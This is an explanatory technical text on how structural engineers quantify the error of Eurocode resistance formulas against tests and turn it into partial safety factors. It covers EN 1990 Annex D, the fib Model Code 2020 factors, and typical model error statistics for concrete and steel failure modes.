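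Monti and Petrone recommend three checks before anyone relies on such figures. The points should lie evenly along a straight line, the errors should follow a normal distribution, and their spread should not grow with the prediction. In the six tests, the average distance from the fitted line is 11 kN for the three smaller specimens and 16 kN for the three larger ones, so the spread in kilonewtons appears to grow. As percentages, the distances average 8% and 7%. Six tests are too few to be conclusive, but they fit the multiplicative form better than the additive one. Monti and Petrone's usual remedy for a growing spread is to take logarithms of both loads. Step 4 of Annex D, which takes logarithms of the ratios, has much the same effect.

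### When the error depends on an input

In step 5 the engineer checks whether the tests are compatible with the assumptions behind the formula. If the scatter is too large for economical design, EN 1990 lets the engineer either add an influence that the formula ignored or divide the tests into subsets within which that influence is roughly constant. To find out which input matters most, the engineer can sort the tests by each input in turn and compare the results.

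Besides large scatter, another reason for doing this is that when θ rises or falls with an input, a single average hides the cases in which the formula is unsafe. A doctoral thesis by Moccia at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne gives an example from 264 tests on short reinforced concrete columns in pure compression, with concrete strengths from 24 to 200 MPa. Moccia and colleagues first calculated each column's strength as in Eurocode 2, by adding the strength of the full concrete section to that of the steel bars. The formula was too cautious below about 50 MPa. Above that it clearly overestimated the strength, and the ratio kept falling as the concrete became stronger.

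The researchers tried other simplifications before they found one that worked. A column has a core, which steel hoops hold together, and an outer cover, which can break away. One simplification assumed that the cover was gone and that the hoops gave the core its full extra strength, but the results were unsatisfactory and far too cautious for the weaker concretes. Another took the higher of this strength and the Eurocode strength for each column. It was also unsatisfactory, with an average ratio of 0.92 and a coefficient of variation of 16.5%. Adding the hoops' contribution to the strength of the full section improved the predictions below 40 MPa but worsened them for stronger concrete.

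What these calculations left out was brittleness. Strong concrete loses its resistance abruptly after its peak, so the cover may already be failing when the core reaches its maximum, and adding the two peak strengths together overestimates the total. Moccia and colleagues therefore multiplied the concrete strength by

ηcc = (30/fc)^(1/3), but not more than 1

where fc is the cylinder strength of the concrete in MPa. The factor is 1 at 30 MPa, 0.79 at 60 MPa and 0.67 at 100 MPa. They left the extra strength from the hoops unreduced. With this change the trend disappeared and the scatter was low. The ratio also showed no trend with the amount or yield strength of the bars and hoops, or with the size of the core.

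This is the better of the two remedies, because the correction has a physical explanation and applies smoothly over the whole range. Aurelio Muttoni, a co-author of the study, originally developed the factor for concrete panels in shear, so the researchers did not invent it to fit these 264 columns.

Sýkora, Holický and Krejsa found a stronger trend in their 200 beams with stirrups, and divided the beams into subsets to deal with it. For every beam in the database, the governing part of the Eurocode formula makes the shear resistance proportional to the strength of the stirrups, with no separate contribution from the concrete. The neglected contribution is relatively large in beams with few stirrups, which probably explains why they were much stronger than predicted.

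To find the trend, the researchers compared θ with each input using the correlation coefficient and the coefficient of determination, R². The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. R² measures how much of the variation in θ a fitted line or curve accounts for. They considered a relationship significant if R² and the absolute value of the correlation were both above 0.5. For stirrup strength, a straight line gave a correlation of −0.68 and an R² of 0.46, and an exponential curve gave −0.75 and 0.56. Beam depth, concrete strength and most other inputs had correlations below 0.2 in absolute value.

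| Stirrup strength | Tests | Average θ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 MPa | 147 | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| 1 to 2 MPa | 45 | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| Above 2 MPa | 8 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| All beams | 200 | 1.32 | 0.34 |

The formula is unsafe for the most heavily reinforced beams, which carried only about three quarters of the predicted load, even though the average of 1.32 for all the beams suggests that it is cautious. Part of the overall V of 0.34 came from mixing three groups with different averages, rather than from random scatter.

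If each test counted equally, the three subset averages in the table would combine to about 1.46, not 1.32. The figure is lower because Sýkora and colleagues used the Annex D method, which gives more weight to beams with large predictions, and heavily reinforced beams tend to have large predictions.

Subsets have two drawbacks. First, some may contain very few tests, as EN 1990 warns. Sýkora and colleagues call their figures for heavily reinforced beams indicative because they come from only eight tests. (The next section covers the extra margin that codes require when tests are few.) Second, the average jumps at each boundary. A beam with a stirrup strength of 1.99 MPa is assigned an average θ of 1.25, while a practically identical beam with 2.01 MPa is assigned 0.76.

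A regression avoids the jump by making θ a continuous function of the input. The exponential curve has the form

θ = exp(b0 + b1 × stirrup strength)

where b0 and b1 are constants that the researchers fit to the tests. Multiplying the code formula by this curve would give a corrected formula, with only the scatter around the curve left as model uncertainty. A regression with all the shear parameters raised R² to 0.68, but Sýkora and colleagues judged a θ that depends on eight variables impractical.

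Regression can also pick out the wrong input. In a review, Sýkora, Červenka and Holický compare two studies of beams without stirrups. Both found that θ falls as beams become deeper. One also found a trend with the ratio of shear span (the distance from the load to the support) to depth, but none with the other parameters. The other found a trend with the amount of lengthwise steel. The reviewers leave the disagreement for further research. One possible cause is that inputs tend to vary together in test databases. If most of the deep beams in a database also had little steel, the data alone could not show which of the two affected θ.

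Not every trend needs correcting. Sýkora and colleagues cite a textbook rule that a formula captures the essential behaviour if θ has suitably small scatter or is statistically independent of the inputs. Engineers decide in practice how small the scatter should be, but whatever they decide, θ applies only within the range of the tests, which for Moccia's columns ends at 200 MPa.

### Removing the laboratory's own errors

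The scatter in the ratios comes partly from the tests. Load gauges have limited accuracy, friction in the supports can carry some of the load, and laboratories may load specimens at different speeds. Errors in the formula's inputs also add scatter. Technicians usually measure concrete strength on separate cylinders from the same batch, and the concrete in the specimen may be stronger or weaker. Monti and Petrone note that the formula's apparent error includes these input errors, though they expect the formula's own limitations to account for most of it.

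An engineer who uses the raw scatter asks every future structure to carry a margin for inaccurate laboratory gauges. Some of the margin would also count twice, because the partial factor for the material already allows for variation in concrete strength. If the errors are independent and fairly small, their squares add up:

V² (observed) = V² (formula) + V² (tests)

Subtracting the test part leaves the part that belongs to the formula. If the loads in the six-test example had errors of 2% and the measured properties had errors equivalent to 4% of the resistance, the corrected value would be

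√(0.087² − 0.02² − 0.04²) = 0.075

The International Federation for Structural Concrete (fib) uses a correction of this kind in its 2020 Model Code, which serves as a basis for future Eurocodes. *Probabilistic Models for Resistance Variables in fib Model Code 2020* (Sýkora, Botte and colleagues, 2022) explains the figures for short columns. Moccia and colleagues had found an average θ of 1.02 and a coefficient of variation of 0.087 in column tests with concrete of up to 100 MPa. Allowing for typical variability in the tests and in the test parameters reduced the coefficient to 0.07. By the formula above, the variability removed had a coefficient of variation of about 0.05.

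That 0.05 strongly affects the result, but it is based on typical values rather than repeated tests of identical columns. If the true figure were 0.03, the formula's own scatter would be 0.082, and if it were 0.07, only 0.052. An engineer who assumes too much test error will make a formula look better than it is. Subtraction also doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If friction in the test rig always carries 3% of the load, every ratio is about 3% too high, and that bias has to be removed from the average ratio.

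For steel members, Nadolski and Sykora made no correction for test error, which they assumed was small. Their review suggests that test conditions can still matter. In one study designed to minimise their influence, 12 steel beams in bending had a coefficient of variation of only 0.023. The coefficient was 0.11 in a collection of Canadian bending tests spanning 80 years. The comparison is rough because the Canadian collection mixed rolled and welded beams, but differences between laboratories and decades probably account for some of the gap.

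Even after laboratory errors are removed, conditions in a real structure may be worse than those in the laboratory. Moccia and colleagues found that columns cast lying on their side were about 7% stronger, relative to the prediction, than columns cast upright. Water rises through fresh concrete as the solids settle, and in an upright column it can leave voids beneath the hoops. Nadolski and Sykora recommend widening the scatter or adjusting the average where real conditions differ significantly from those in the tests. They say this requires expert judgement in most cases.

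### Using earlier knowledge when tests are few

EN 1990 does not allow a classical statistical interpretation when there is only one test, or very few. Engineers can still use Bayesian methods, which start from what they knew before the tests, called the prior, and revise it using the results. The prior might come from tests on similar members or from the judgement of specialists.

A simple way to set the strength of a prior is to treat it as a number of imaginary tests. The draft fib Model Code gives no such number for its own figures. Following a background document to the Eurocodes, Sýkora, Botte and colleagues suggest that its averages might count as 1 to 5 tests and its standard deviations as 3 to 10, with the lower numbers typical of concrete and the higher ones of steel.

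Suppose that, before the six tests, specialists expected an average θ of 1.00 and gave this the weight of three tests. The revised average is

(3 × 1.00 + 6 × 1.05) / 9 = 1.03

The scatter changes in a similar way. If the specialists expected a standard deviation of 0.15, and that estimate counts as much as five tests, the six ratios lower it to about 0.12, because their own standard deviation is 0.09. After 60 more tests with the same results, the prior would hardly matter.

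Bayesian regression applies the same idea to a trend. Ordinary regression gives one best value for each constant in the fitted curve. The Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values with their probabilities, so the engineer can include that uncertainty when predicting the strength of a new member. For the beams with stirrups, the prediction would be fairly precise where there are 147 tests and much less so where there are eight. JCSS considers Bayesian regression the usual tool when tests are few and both the inputs and the failure loads contain measurement errors. Errors in the inputs need special treatment because they tend to make a trend look flatter than it is. If the recorded stirrup strengths were wrong by random amounts, some lightly reinforced beams would be recorded as heavily reinforced and vice versa, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

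In many cases, JCSS adds, no good and consistent set of tests exists, and the statistics of θ come purely from engineering judgement. A Bayesian calculation then depends almost entirely on the prior, and a poor prior can distort the result. Suppose an engineer studying the eight heavily reinforced beams took the average of 1.56 from the lightly reinforced ones as a prior and gave it the weight of five tests. The revised average would be (5 × 1.56 + 8 × 0.76)/13, or 1.07, so a formula that overestimated the strength of those eight beams would appear slightly cautious. EN 1990 guards against this by requiring prior information, like the tests, to come from an identified and sufficiently homogeneous population.

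## How does measured error become a factor?

Tests give an average and a scatter for θ. To turn these into a factor, code writers have to decide how unfavourable a value of θ the design should allow for. The resulting factor depends heavily on α, the share of the target β that they assign to model error. They can assume an α and give model error its own factor, or combine model error with the other uncertainties and calculate one factor for all of them.

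### One formula, two answers

The design value of a lognormal θ, as in the earlier check on the 1.06 for nonlinear analysis, is

θd = μ × exp(−α × β × V)

Codes divide the calculated resistance by a factor instead of multiplying it by θd, so the factor is the reciprocal:

γRd = 1 / [μ × exp(−α × β × V)]

More scatter raises the factor, and a formula that is cautious on average (μ above 1) lowers it.

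In their 2012 paper on reinforced concrete, Sýkora and colleagues take the example of a formula that is right on average and has a V of 0.2. With β at 3.8 and α at 0.32, the factor is exp(0.32 × 3.8 × 0.2), or 1.28. With α at 0.8 it is exp(0.8 × 3.8 × 0.2), or 1.84. (The exact lognormal expressions give 1.30 and 1.86. EN 1990 permits the shorter form for a V below 0.2.)

A factor of 1.28 covers members that reach at least 78% of their calculated resistance, and about one member in nine would fall short of that. A factor of 1.84 covers members that reach at least 54%, and only about one in 850 would fall short. Choosing 0.32 assumes that model error is a secondary risk, so the design need only allow for a moderately bad model error when something else has gone badly wrong. Choosing 0.8 treats model error as the dominant risk on the resistance side.

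For shear in beams with stirrups, the choice of α determines whether the factor raises or lowers the calculated resistance. Sýkora and colleagues use an average θ of 1.7 and a V of 0.35 for these beams. With α at 0.32, the factor is 0.9, which would let the engineer raise the calculated resistance by 11%. With α at 0.8, it is 1.7, which cuts the resistance by 41%. Raising the resistance would be dangerous for the most heavily reinforced beams, which carried only about three quarters of the predicted load in tests.

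### Why 0.8 cannot apply to everything

*Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) gives the resistance factor for steel members as γM = γRd × γm, where γRd covers the formula and dimensions and γm covers the strength of the steel. EN 1990's α value of 0.8 is the allowance for resistance as a whole, so using it to calculate both factors would count that allowance twice.

Suppose that the material and the formula each have a V of 0.15 and are both right on average. At α = 0.8 each factor is exp(3.04 × 0.15), or 1.58, and their product is 2.49. Using both factors amounts to assuming that the same member has a material weakness and a formula error that each occur only once in 850 cases. If the two are independent, they occur together in about one member in 700,000.

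The total scatter in resistance is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.212, so the factor that meets the target is exp(3.04 × 0.212), or 1.91. A factor of 2.49 would make members about 30% stronger than the target requires, and their real resistance would fall below the design value about once in 120,000 cases instead of once in 850.

This is why Sýkora and colleagues chose 0.32. They followed a working draft from an fib group that applied EN 1990's rule for accompanying loads to model error. In the example, 0.8 for the material and 0.32 for the formula give a combined factor of exp(3.8 × 0.15 × 1.12), or 1.89, close to the required 1.91. For any two independent variables, the rule gives an exponent at most about 1% too low or 8% too high, provided that the variable with more scatter gets the 0.8.

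That condition fails for the case in which the choice matters most. For independent variables that multiply together, the correct share is

α = 0.8 × Vθ / VR

where Vθ is the scatter of the model error and VR is the scatter of the whole resistance. An α of 0.32 is correct when Vθ is 0.4 of VR. If Vθ is 0.2, VR would have to be 0.5, which is far more than ordinary variation in concrete, steel and dimensions could produce.

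Shear in members without stirrups is an example of the problem. Sýkora and colleagues use a V of 0.2 for the formula's error. Because the formula takes the cube root of the concrete strength, variation in the concrete has little effect on the calculated resistance. With the scatter that the new Eurocode 2 assumes for concrete and depth, everything apart from the formula contributes a V of only about 0.07. Model error therefore dominates, and its α is about 0.75. Using an α of 0.8 for the material and 0.32 for the formula gives a combined factor of 1.59, but 1.91 is needed. Swapping the two values gives 2.01, which is slightly cautious. A model factor of 1.28 is therefore too low for this type of failure, and 1.84 is much closer.

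Sýkora and colleagues cite Taerwe, who concluded that model error deserves special calibration once V reaches 0.2. For smaller values, Taerwe tentatively suggested that no extra factor is needed if the formulas are conservative. For common cases, an fib expert group proposed a fixed model error factor of 1.05 where concrete strength governs and 1.025 where reinforcement does, each multiplied by 1.05 for errors in dimensions. With α at 0.32, a factor of 1.05 is enough for an unbiased formula with a V of about 0.04.

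For steel members, neither 0.32 nor 0.8 fits well. Nadolski and colleagues assume a V of 0.05 to 0.08 for the resistance itself and 0.05 to 0.10 for the error in its formula. At the midpoints of these ranges, the α for model error is about 0.6. They use a computer to adjust the partial factors repeatedly until the reliability of a weighted set of typical structures is as close as possible to the target, so they don't have to fix α in advance. This method takes much more work and requires complete statistics for every load and strength.

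### Adding the variances

A simpler way to avoid assuming an α is to calculate one factor for the whole resistance. When independent variables multiply together, the variances of their logarithms add, so the squares of small coefficients of variation approximately add too. The draft of fib's 2020 Model Code uses this method for its material factors. As Sýkora and colleagues explain in their paper on the draft, it treats the resistance of a short column or a beam in bending as a product of four quantities: the model error θ, a dimension a, the conversion factor η and the material strength f. The combined scatter is

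VR = √(Vθ² + Va² + Vη² + Vf²)

and the partial factor is

γM = exp(α × β × VR − 1.645 × Vf) / (μθ × μa × μη)

The term with 1.645 appears because engineers start from the characteristic strength, which already lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average. Without this term, the design would include that part of the margin twice. The averages in the denominator correct for any quantity that tends to be higher or lower than the value used in the design.

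For concrete, the governing case is a short column that fails by crushing. The factor η converts the strength of test cylinders to the strength of the finished column.

| Quantity | Average relative to design assumption | V | V² | Share of VR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error, θ | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.0049 | 16% |
| Area of the column, a | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 5% |
| Conversion factor, η | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 47% |
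| Cylinder strength, f | 1.18 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 32% |
| Total | | 0.176 | 0.0309 | 100% |

(The formula allows for the 1.18 through the term with 1.645, so it doesn't appear in the denominator.) With α at 0.8 and β at 3.8, the factor is

γC = exp(3.04 × 0.176 − 1.645 × 0.10) / (1.02 × 0.95) = 1.49

which the Model Code rounds to the familiar 1.5. The same formula also reproduces the draft's factors for other consequences of failure. A target β of 3.3 gives 1.39 and one of 4.3 gives 1.60, against recommended values of 1.4 and 1.6. Eurocodes keep the material factors the same in all three classes and adjust the load factors instead.

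Setting Vθ to zero and μθ to 1 removes the model error, but lowers the factor only from 1.49 to 1.46. The scatter in the model error adds only 4.5% to the factor, because a V of 0.07 adds little to a sum of squares that already includes 0.12 and 0.10. The formula is also slightly conservative, which lowers the factor by 2%. If the model error had twice as much scatter, the factor would be 1.68.

The model error's share of the scatter, 0.07/0.176, is also 0.4, so its α is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. This is the value that the 2012 paper took from the rule for accompanying loads, so its assumption is correct for crushing columns, although it was too low for shear.

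This calculation gives one explanation of what the 1.5 covers, though not a historical one, since the factor is much older. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the concrete in the real structure. The average of 0.95 applies to the tops of columns, where the concrete is weaker. Sýkora and colleagues mention an average of 1.0 for other regions, which would lower the factor to 1.42, a larger change than removing the model error altogether. Without the correction for laboratory errors, which reduced Vθ from 0.087 to 0.07, the factor would be only slightly higher, at 1.53.

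### When model error lowers the factor

For reinforcing steel, the governing case is a beam or slab that fails in bending when the steel yields. The yield strength has a V of 0.045, and there is no conversion factor. The bending formula has an average θ of 1.09 and a V of 0.045. The critical dimension is the effective depth, the distance from the compressed face of the member to the centre of the steel bars. Its statistics depend on its nominal value d in millimetres:

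μd = 1 − 0.05 × (200/d)^(2/3)

Vd = 0.05 × (200/d)^(2/3)

At a depth of 200 mm, the average is 0.95 and the V is 0.05, so the bars typically lie about 10 mm too close to the compressed face. The combined scatter is √(0.045² + 0.05² + 0.045²), or 0.081, and the factor is

γS = exp(3.04 × 0.081 − 1.645 × 0.045) / (1.09 × 0.95) = 1.15

This matches the recommended value. (The paper's summary of inputs lists the depth with an average of 1 and a V of 0.04. Those figures would give only 1.07, so the recommended factor must rest on the equations.)

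This time, removing the model error raises the factor from 1.15 to 1.20. The scatter of the bending formula adds about 4% to the factor, but beams carry on average 9% more than the formula predicts, which lowers the factor by 8%. If a new bending formula had the same scatter but an average θ of exactly 1, γS would have to rise to 1.25 to keep the same reliability.

The 1.09 comes from bending tests in which the calculated strain in the steel was around 1 to 1.5%. Sýkora and colleagues report that the average and the scatter tend to grow with the strain. A likely reason is that the formula ignores the strength steel gains as it stretches beyond yielding. Heavily reinforced beams, in which the steel stretches less before the concrete crushes, may therefore exceed their calculated strength by less.

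The second-generation Eurocode 2 uses the same joint method. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* gives the inputs for its new factor γV, which covers shear in members without shear reinforcement and punching, where a column breaks through a slab. Because the resistance depends on the cube root of concrete strength, the method divides the V of the cylinder strength and of the conversion factor by three:

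VR = √[(0.10/3)² + (0.12/3)² + 0.05² + 0.107² + 0.046²] = 0.137

The 0.05 is for the effective depth, the 0.107 for model error, and the 0.046 for lesser influences such as the size of the stones in the concrete. On average, the resistance is 1.085 times the value calculated from characteristic strength and nominal dimensions. The factor is therefore exp(3.04 × 0.137)/1.085, or 1.40. The 1.085 already includes the difference between mean and characteristic strength, so the formula needs no separate term with 1.645. The 0.107 was calibrated for punching, and the code applies the resulting factor to ordinary shear as well.

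In the next table, the model error enters in two stages, first its scatter and then its average.

| Failure | Model error's share of VR² | Factor without model error | With its scatter | With its scatter and average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing of a short column | 16% | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Bending | 31% | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Shear and punching without shear reinforcement | 61% | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.40 |

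Model error raises the final factor by more than a few per cent only in shear, and even there the formula's conservatism offsets more than half of the increase. A small difference between the first and last factors can therefore result from two larger effects that cancel. The cancellation holds only while the code keeps the tested formula.

*Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* notes that the joint method suits only resistances that are products of their variables, with small coefficients of variation. EN 1990 limits the combined V to 0.20, and the concrete factor's combined V of 0.176 is close to that limit.

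### When the structure already exists

Engineers who assess an old building can measure properties that a designer has to assume. They can test drilled cores of the concrete, which removes the uncertain conversion factor, and locate the steel bars. No measurement of the building removes the error in the formula itself.

For a beam in bending, measuring the effective depth changes its average from 0.95 to 1 and its V from 0.05 to 0.01. γS would then fall from 1.15 to 1.04 for the same design target. The model error's share of the variance would rise from 31% to 49%, because the depth would contribute almost nothing to it.

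The draft Model Code also allows a lower target for existing structures, an annual β of 3.3 with α at 0.7. This lowers the calculated factor to 0.99, and the recommended value is 1.0. A factor of 1.0 still includes some margin because the bending formula is conservative. If the average θ were 1 instead of 1.09, the factor would be 1.08. The corresponding factor for concrete is 1.15. Sýkora and colleagues note that these values may be too low where a failure would kill people, and that engineers should then use a higher target.

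### The last two steps of Annex D

Annex D of EN 1990 also combines the variances, but it adds a correction for the number of tests. The annex's first five steps produce the average correction b and the scatter Vδ, which were 1.038 and 0.087 in the six-test example.

Step 6 supplies the scatter of the inputs, such as material strength and dimensions. Engineers can take it from the test specimens only if the specimens vary as much as real members do. BSI's text says that they generally do not, so engineers normally take the figures from prior knowledge. A laboratory that casts all its beams from one batch of concrete, for example, will see much less variation than a contractor who builds with hundreds of batches.

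Step 7 combines this scatter, Vrt, with the model error. For small values,

Vr² = Vδ² + Vrt²

The engineer then calculates the characteristic resistance:

rk = b × grt(Xm) × exp(−k∞ × αrt × Qrt − kn × αδ × Qδ − 0.5 × Q²)

Here grt(Xm) is the formula's result for average material properties and dimensions. Qrt is the standard deviation of the logarithm for the inputs, Qδ is the same for the model error, and Q is for the two together. They are nearly equal to Vrt, Vδ and Vr. The weights αrt = Qrt/Q and αδ = Qδ/Q are each source's share of the total scatter. The last term, 0.5 × Q², is a small correction because a lognormal variable's median is below its average. The Model Code and the new Eurocode 2 omit this term.

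The fractile factors k∞ and kn set how many standard deviations the result lies below the average. For unlimited tests, the factor is k∞ = 1.64, the usual 5% point. The inputs always get k∞, because their scatter comes from long experience. The model error gets kn, which is larger because the engineer has estimated its scatter from a limited number of tests. With 100 tests or more, EN 1990 uses k∞ for both, and the exponent becomes −k∞ × Q − 0.5 × Q².

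The engineer can obtain a design value by dividing the characteristic resistance by a partial factor from the relevant Eurocode, or by calculating the design resistance directly. The direct method uses the same expression as for the characteristic resistance but with larger fractile factors, 3.04 (0.8 × 3.8) for the inputs and kd,n for the model error. Dividing the nominal resistance, calculated from the values a designer would use, by this design resistance gives the formula's partial factor.

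### The price of few tests

This table shows the effect of the number of tests alone, assuming that the formula's error is the only source of scatter and that Vδ is 0.087, as in the six-test example. The last column gives the multiplier that the direct method applies to the average resistance.

| Number of tests | kn (characteristic) | kd,n (design) | Design multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.63 | 11.40 | 0.37 |
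| 5 | 2.33 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 6.36 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 4.51 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 3.64 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 3.44 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 3.04 | 0.77 |

With six tests, the design resistance is 0.57 of the average, a quarter lower than the 0.77 for unlimited tests with the same scatter. Once the correction b is included, the engineer has to divide the calculated resistance by 1.68 instead of 1.26. Going from six tests to ten would recover about half of the loss, while going from 20 to 30 gains very little. With three tests or fewer, EN 1990 gives no design factor unless the engineer already knows the scatter.

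The fractile factors for unknown scatter come from Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails when data are few:

k = t × √(1 + 1/n)

For six tests the square root is 1.08, which covers the uncertainty about the average, while t covers the uncertainty about the scatter. Multiplying the two gives the 2.18 in the table at the 5% point, where t is 2.02, and 6.36 at about 0.1%, where t is 5.89.

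Most of the penalty therefore comes from not knowing the scatter. If earlier tests had established it as 0.087, kd,n for six tests would be 3.33 and the multiplier 0.75, almost as high as with unlimited tests. For a single property, such as the strength of a manufactured product, EN 1990 says it is often preferable to treat V as known and use a cautious upper estimate. In this example an engineer could assume a V of 0.16, nearly twice the measured value, and still get a slightly higher design resistance than the rule for unknown scatter allows. The assumption is justified only if there is good reason to think the true value is no higher.

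The penalty for having few tests is smaller when the inputs also vary. If materials and dimensions add a Vrt of 0.15, the multiplier is 0.58 with unlimited tests and 0.50 with six. The reduction is 13% instead of 25% because the larger fractile factor applies only to the model error's share of the variation.

The route through the characteristic value also reduces the resistance much less than the direct method does. Six tests give a characteristic multiplier of 0.82, only about 5% below the 0.86 for unlimited tests. Dividing 0.82 by 1.13, the factor that connects the characteristic and design values when tests are unlimited, gives 0.73, compared with 0.57 by the direct method. EN 1990 generally prefers this route, provided that the partial factor comes from the normal design procedure and the tests resemble the cases for which the factor was intended. The direct method gives a lower result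 because it uses only six tests to estimate a value that about one member in a thousand should fall below. Taking the factor from the code replaces that extrapolation with experience from other members, which may or may not apply to the new one.

Dividing tests into subsets makes the shortage worse, so EN 1990 lets engineers choose the fractile factor from the number of tests in the original series. For the eight heavily reinforced beams, with an average θ of 0.76 and a V of 0.20, the direct method gives a design resistance of 0.27 times the formula's prediction if the factor is based on eight tests (kd,n = 5.07), and 0.41 times if it is based on all 200. This allowance is reasonable for the scatter, which was similar in all three subsets, but harder to justify for the average, which differed greatly between them. The other 192 beams provide little information about the average of these eight,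 which still has a standard error of about 0.05.

EN 1990 also has a shortcut for engineers who run a few more tests on a formula that many earlier tests have already validated. They multiply the new result by a reduction factor that depends on the largest V seen in the earlier tests. If that V was 0.11, a single specimen that fails at 100 kN gives a characteristic resistance of 70 kN. Two or three specimens that average 100 kN give 80 kN, provided none differs from the average by more than 10%.

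## How large are the errors for different kinds of failure?

Code formulas predict some kinds of failure far better than others. The table gives the average and scatter of θ researchers found by comparing formulas with tests. All the concrete beam figures are for the first-generation Eurocode 2.

| Failure | Tests | Average θ | V | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete column, crushing | not stated | 1.02 | 0.087 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2022 |
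| Concrete beam, bending | 109 | 1.08 | 0.093 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2012 |
| Concrete beam, shear without stirrups | 184 | 0.94 | 0.13 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2012 |
| | 193 | 1.02 | 0.22 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2012 |
| | 744 | 1.14 | 0.24 | Slobbe and colleagues |
| | 718 | 1.75 | 0.33 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2012 |
| Concrete beam, shear with stirrups | 122 | 1.64 | 0.32 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2012 |
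| | 160 | 1.70 | 0.37 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2012 |
| | 123 | 1.83 | 0.40 | Sýkora and colleagues, 2012 |
| Steel beam, bending, uniform moment | 33 | 1.02 | 0.06 | Nadolski and Sykora |
| Steel beam, bending, varying moment | 43 | 1.24 | 0.10 | Nadolski and Sykora |
| Steel beam, buckling sideways, rolled | 144 | 1.11–1.29 | 0.07–0.10 | Nadolski and Sykora |
| Steel beam, buckling sideways, welded | 71 | 1.06–1.31 | 0.12–0.21 | Nadolski and Sykora |
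| Steel column, buckling | over 1,700 in the literature | 1.1–1.2 | 0.1–0.2 | Nadolski and Sykora |
| Steel beam, shear | "large number" | 1.17 | 0.11 | Nadolski and Sykora |

Suppose that a bending formula with a V of 0.093 and a shear formula with a V of 0.24 are both right on average, and that their errors are lognormal. One beam in 850 would then fail in bending at less than 75% of its predicted strength. In shear, the same fraction would fail at less than 48%.

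Some rows are more reliable than others. Some of the shear studies used overlapping sets of tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The 2012 paper also lists an average of 1 and a V of 0.05 for columns that fail by crushing, but a working group had chosen those values to match existing factors. The table therefore uses the measured figures, before the correction for laboratory errors.

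The average of 1.75 for shear without stirrups conflicts with the other three, and Sýkora and colleagues say the discrepancy needs clarifying. The safety factor of 1.5 may have been left in the formula. Without it the average would be 1.17, close to the 1.14 from a database of similar size. But the leftover factor would not explain the larger scatter, because dividing every ratio by 1.5 leaves V unchanged.

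### Why bending is easier to predict than shear

When a concrete beam bends, its lower side stretches and cracks, and the lengthwise steel there carries the tension. Once the steel yields, its force is its area times its yield strength. The compression in the upper part of the beam has to balance this force, so the bending resistance is the force multiplied by the distance between the tension and the compression:

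M = As × fy × (d − 0.5 × As × fy / (b × fc))

where As and fy are the area and yield strength of the steel, fc is the concrete strength, and b and d are the width and effective depth. The concrete strength affects only the small term that is subtracted from d. Suppose that the steel area is 1% of b × d, the steel yields at 500 MPa and the concrete has a strength of 30 MPa. The distance between the two forces is then 0.917d. If the concrete were 20% weaker, the distance would be 0.896d and the beam would lose only about 2% of its bending resistance.

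The formula can therefore represent concrete crudely and still give good results. In the 109 bending tests, θ had no significant correlation with any input, although the steel ranged from 0.25% to 3.5% of the section and the concrete strength from 17 to 45 MPa.

Shear in a beam without stirrups is much more complicated. A diagonal crack divides the beam, and the only steel across it is the lengthwise reinforcement, which runs in the wrong direction to hold it closed effectively. Some of the force passes through the uncracked concrete above the crack, some through friction between the crack's rough faces, and some through the lengthwise bars, which resist being pushed sideways. In *Shear Strength of Members without Transverse Reinforcement*, Cavagnis, Simoes and colleagues (2020) reviewed a series of tests under realistic loading and found that the strength came from a combination of such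 actions, which varied with how the cracks developed and how their faces moved.

An engineer needs to know the exact path of a crack to calculate the friction across it, but not to calculate the force in a yielding bar. Shear failure is also sudden. Yielding steel keeps its force while it stretches, so other bars have time to take up their share, but a shear crack that starts to slip may lose its resistance before the other sources of shear strength reach their peak.

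If the load is close to a support, part of it can travel there directly through an inclined strut of concrete, as in an arch. The Eurocode formula neglects this, so it tends to underestimate the strength of short spans. The study with 184 tests left out beams in which the distance from load to support was less than 2.9 times the depth, which may be one reason its V was only 0.13.

Steel members show the same contrast, but it is milder. A stocky steel beam fails when the metal yields, and the scatter is small. A slender beam may twist and move sideways first, at a load that depends on how straight it was and on stresses left over from manufacture. The scatter is largest for welded beams, whose leftover stresses differ from those in rolled beams.

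The Eurocode's average θ values for steel are higher than the American ones partly because the code writers deliberately included a margin. Nadolski and Sykora explain that the Eurocode's buckling curves correspond to a strength that 5% of members would fall below, while the American curves represent average strength. The American formula has an average θ of 0.99 to 1.00 for beams that buckle sideways under a uniform moment.

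### How a poor formula can get a factor below 1

The table shows even more scatter for beams with stirrups, although stirrups cross the diagonal crack and so ought to make shear strength easier to predict. Much of this scatter, and the high average, arises because the Eurocode formula for these beams leaves out the concrete's contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that the concrete contributes 80 kN in each of two beams. If the stirrups in one carry 100 kN, its real strength is 180 kN and θ is 1.8. If the stirrups in the other carry 400 kN, its real strength is 480 kN and θ is 1.2.

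It does not explain values below 1, which require the formula to overestimate the stirrups' contribution. Sýkora and colleagues cite earlier work which found that shear strength does not grow in proportion to the amount of stirrups, although the formula assumes it does.

A high enough average θ can outweigh the scatter and bring the model factor below 1. With α at 0.32, β at 3.8 and V at 0.35, this happens when the average is above 1.53. This is valid if all the beams belong to one population, because even a beam that happened to be weak would then usually exceed its calculated strength.

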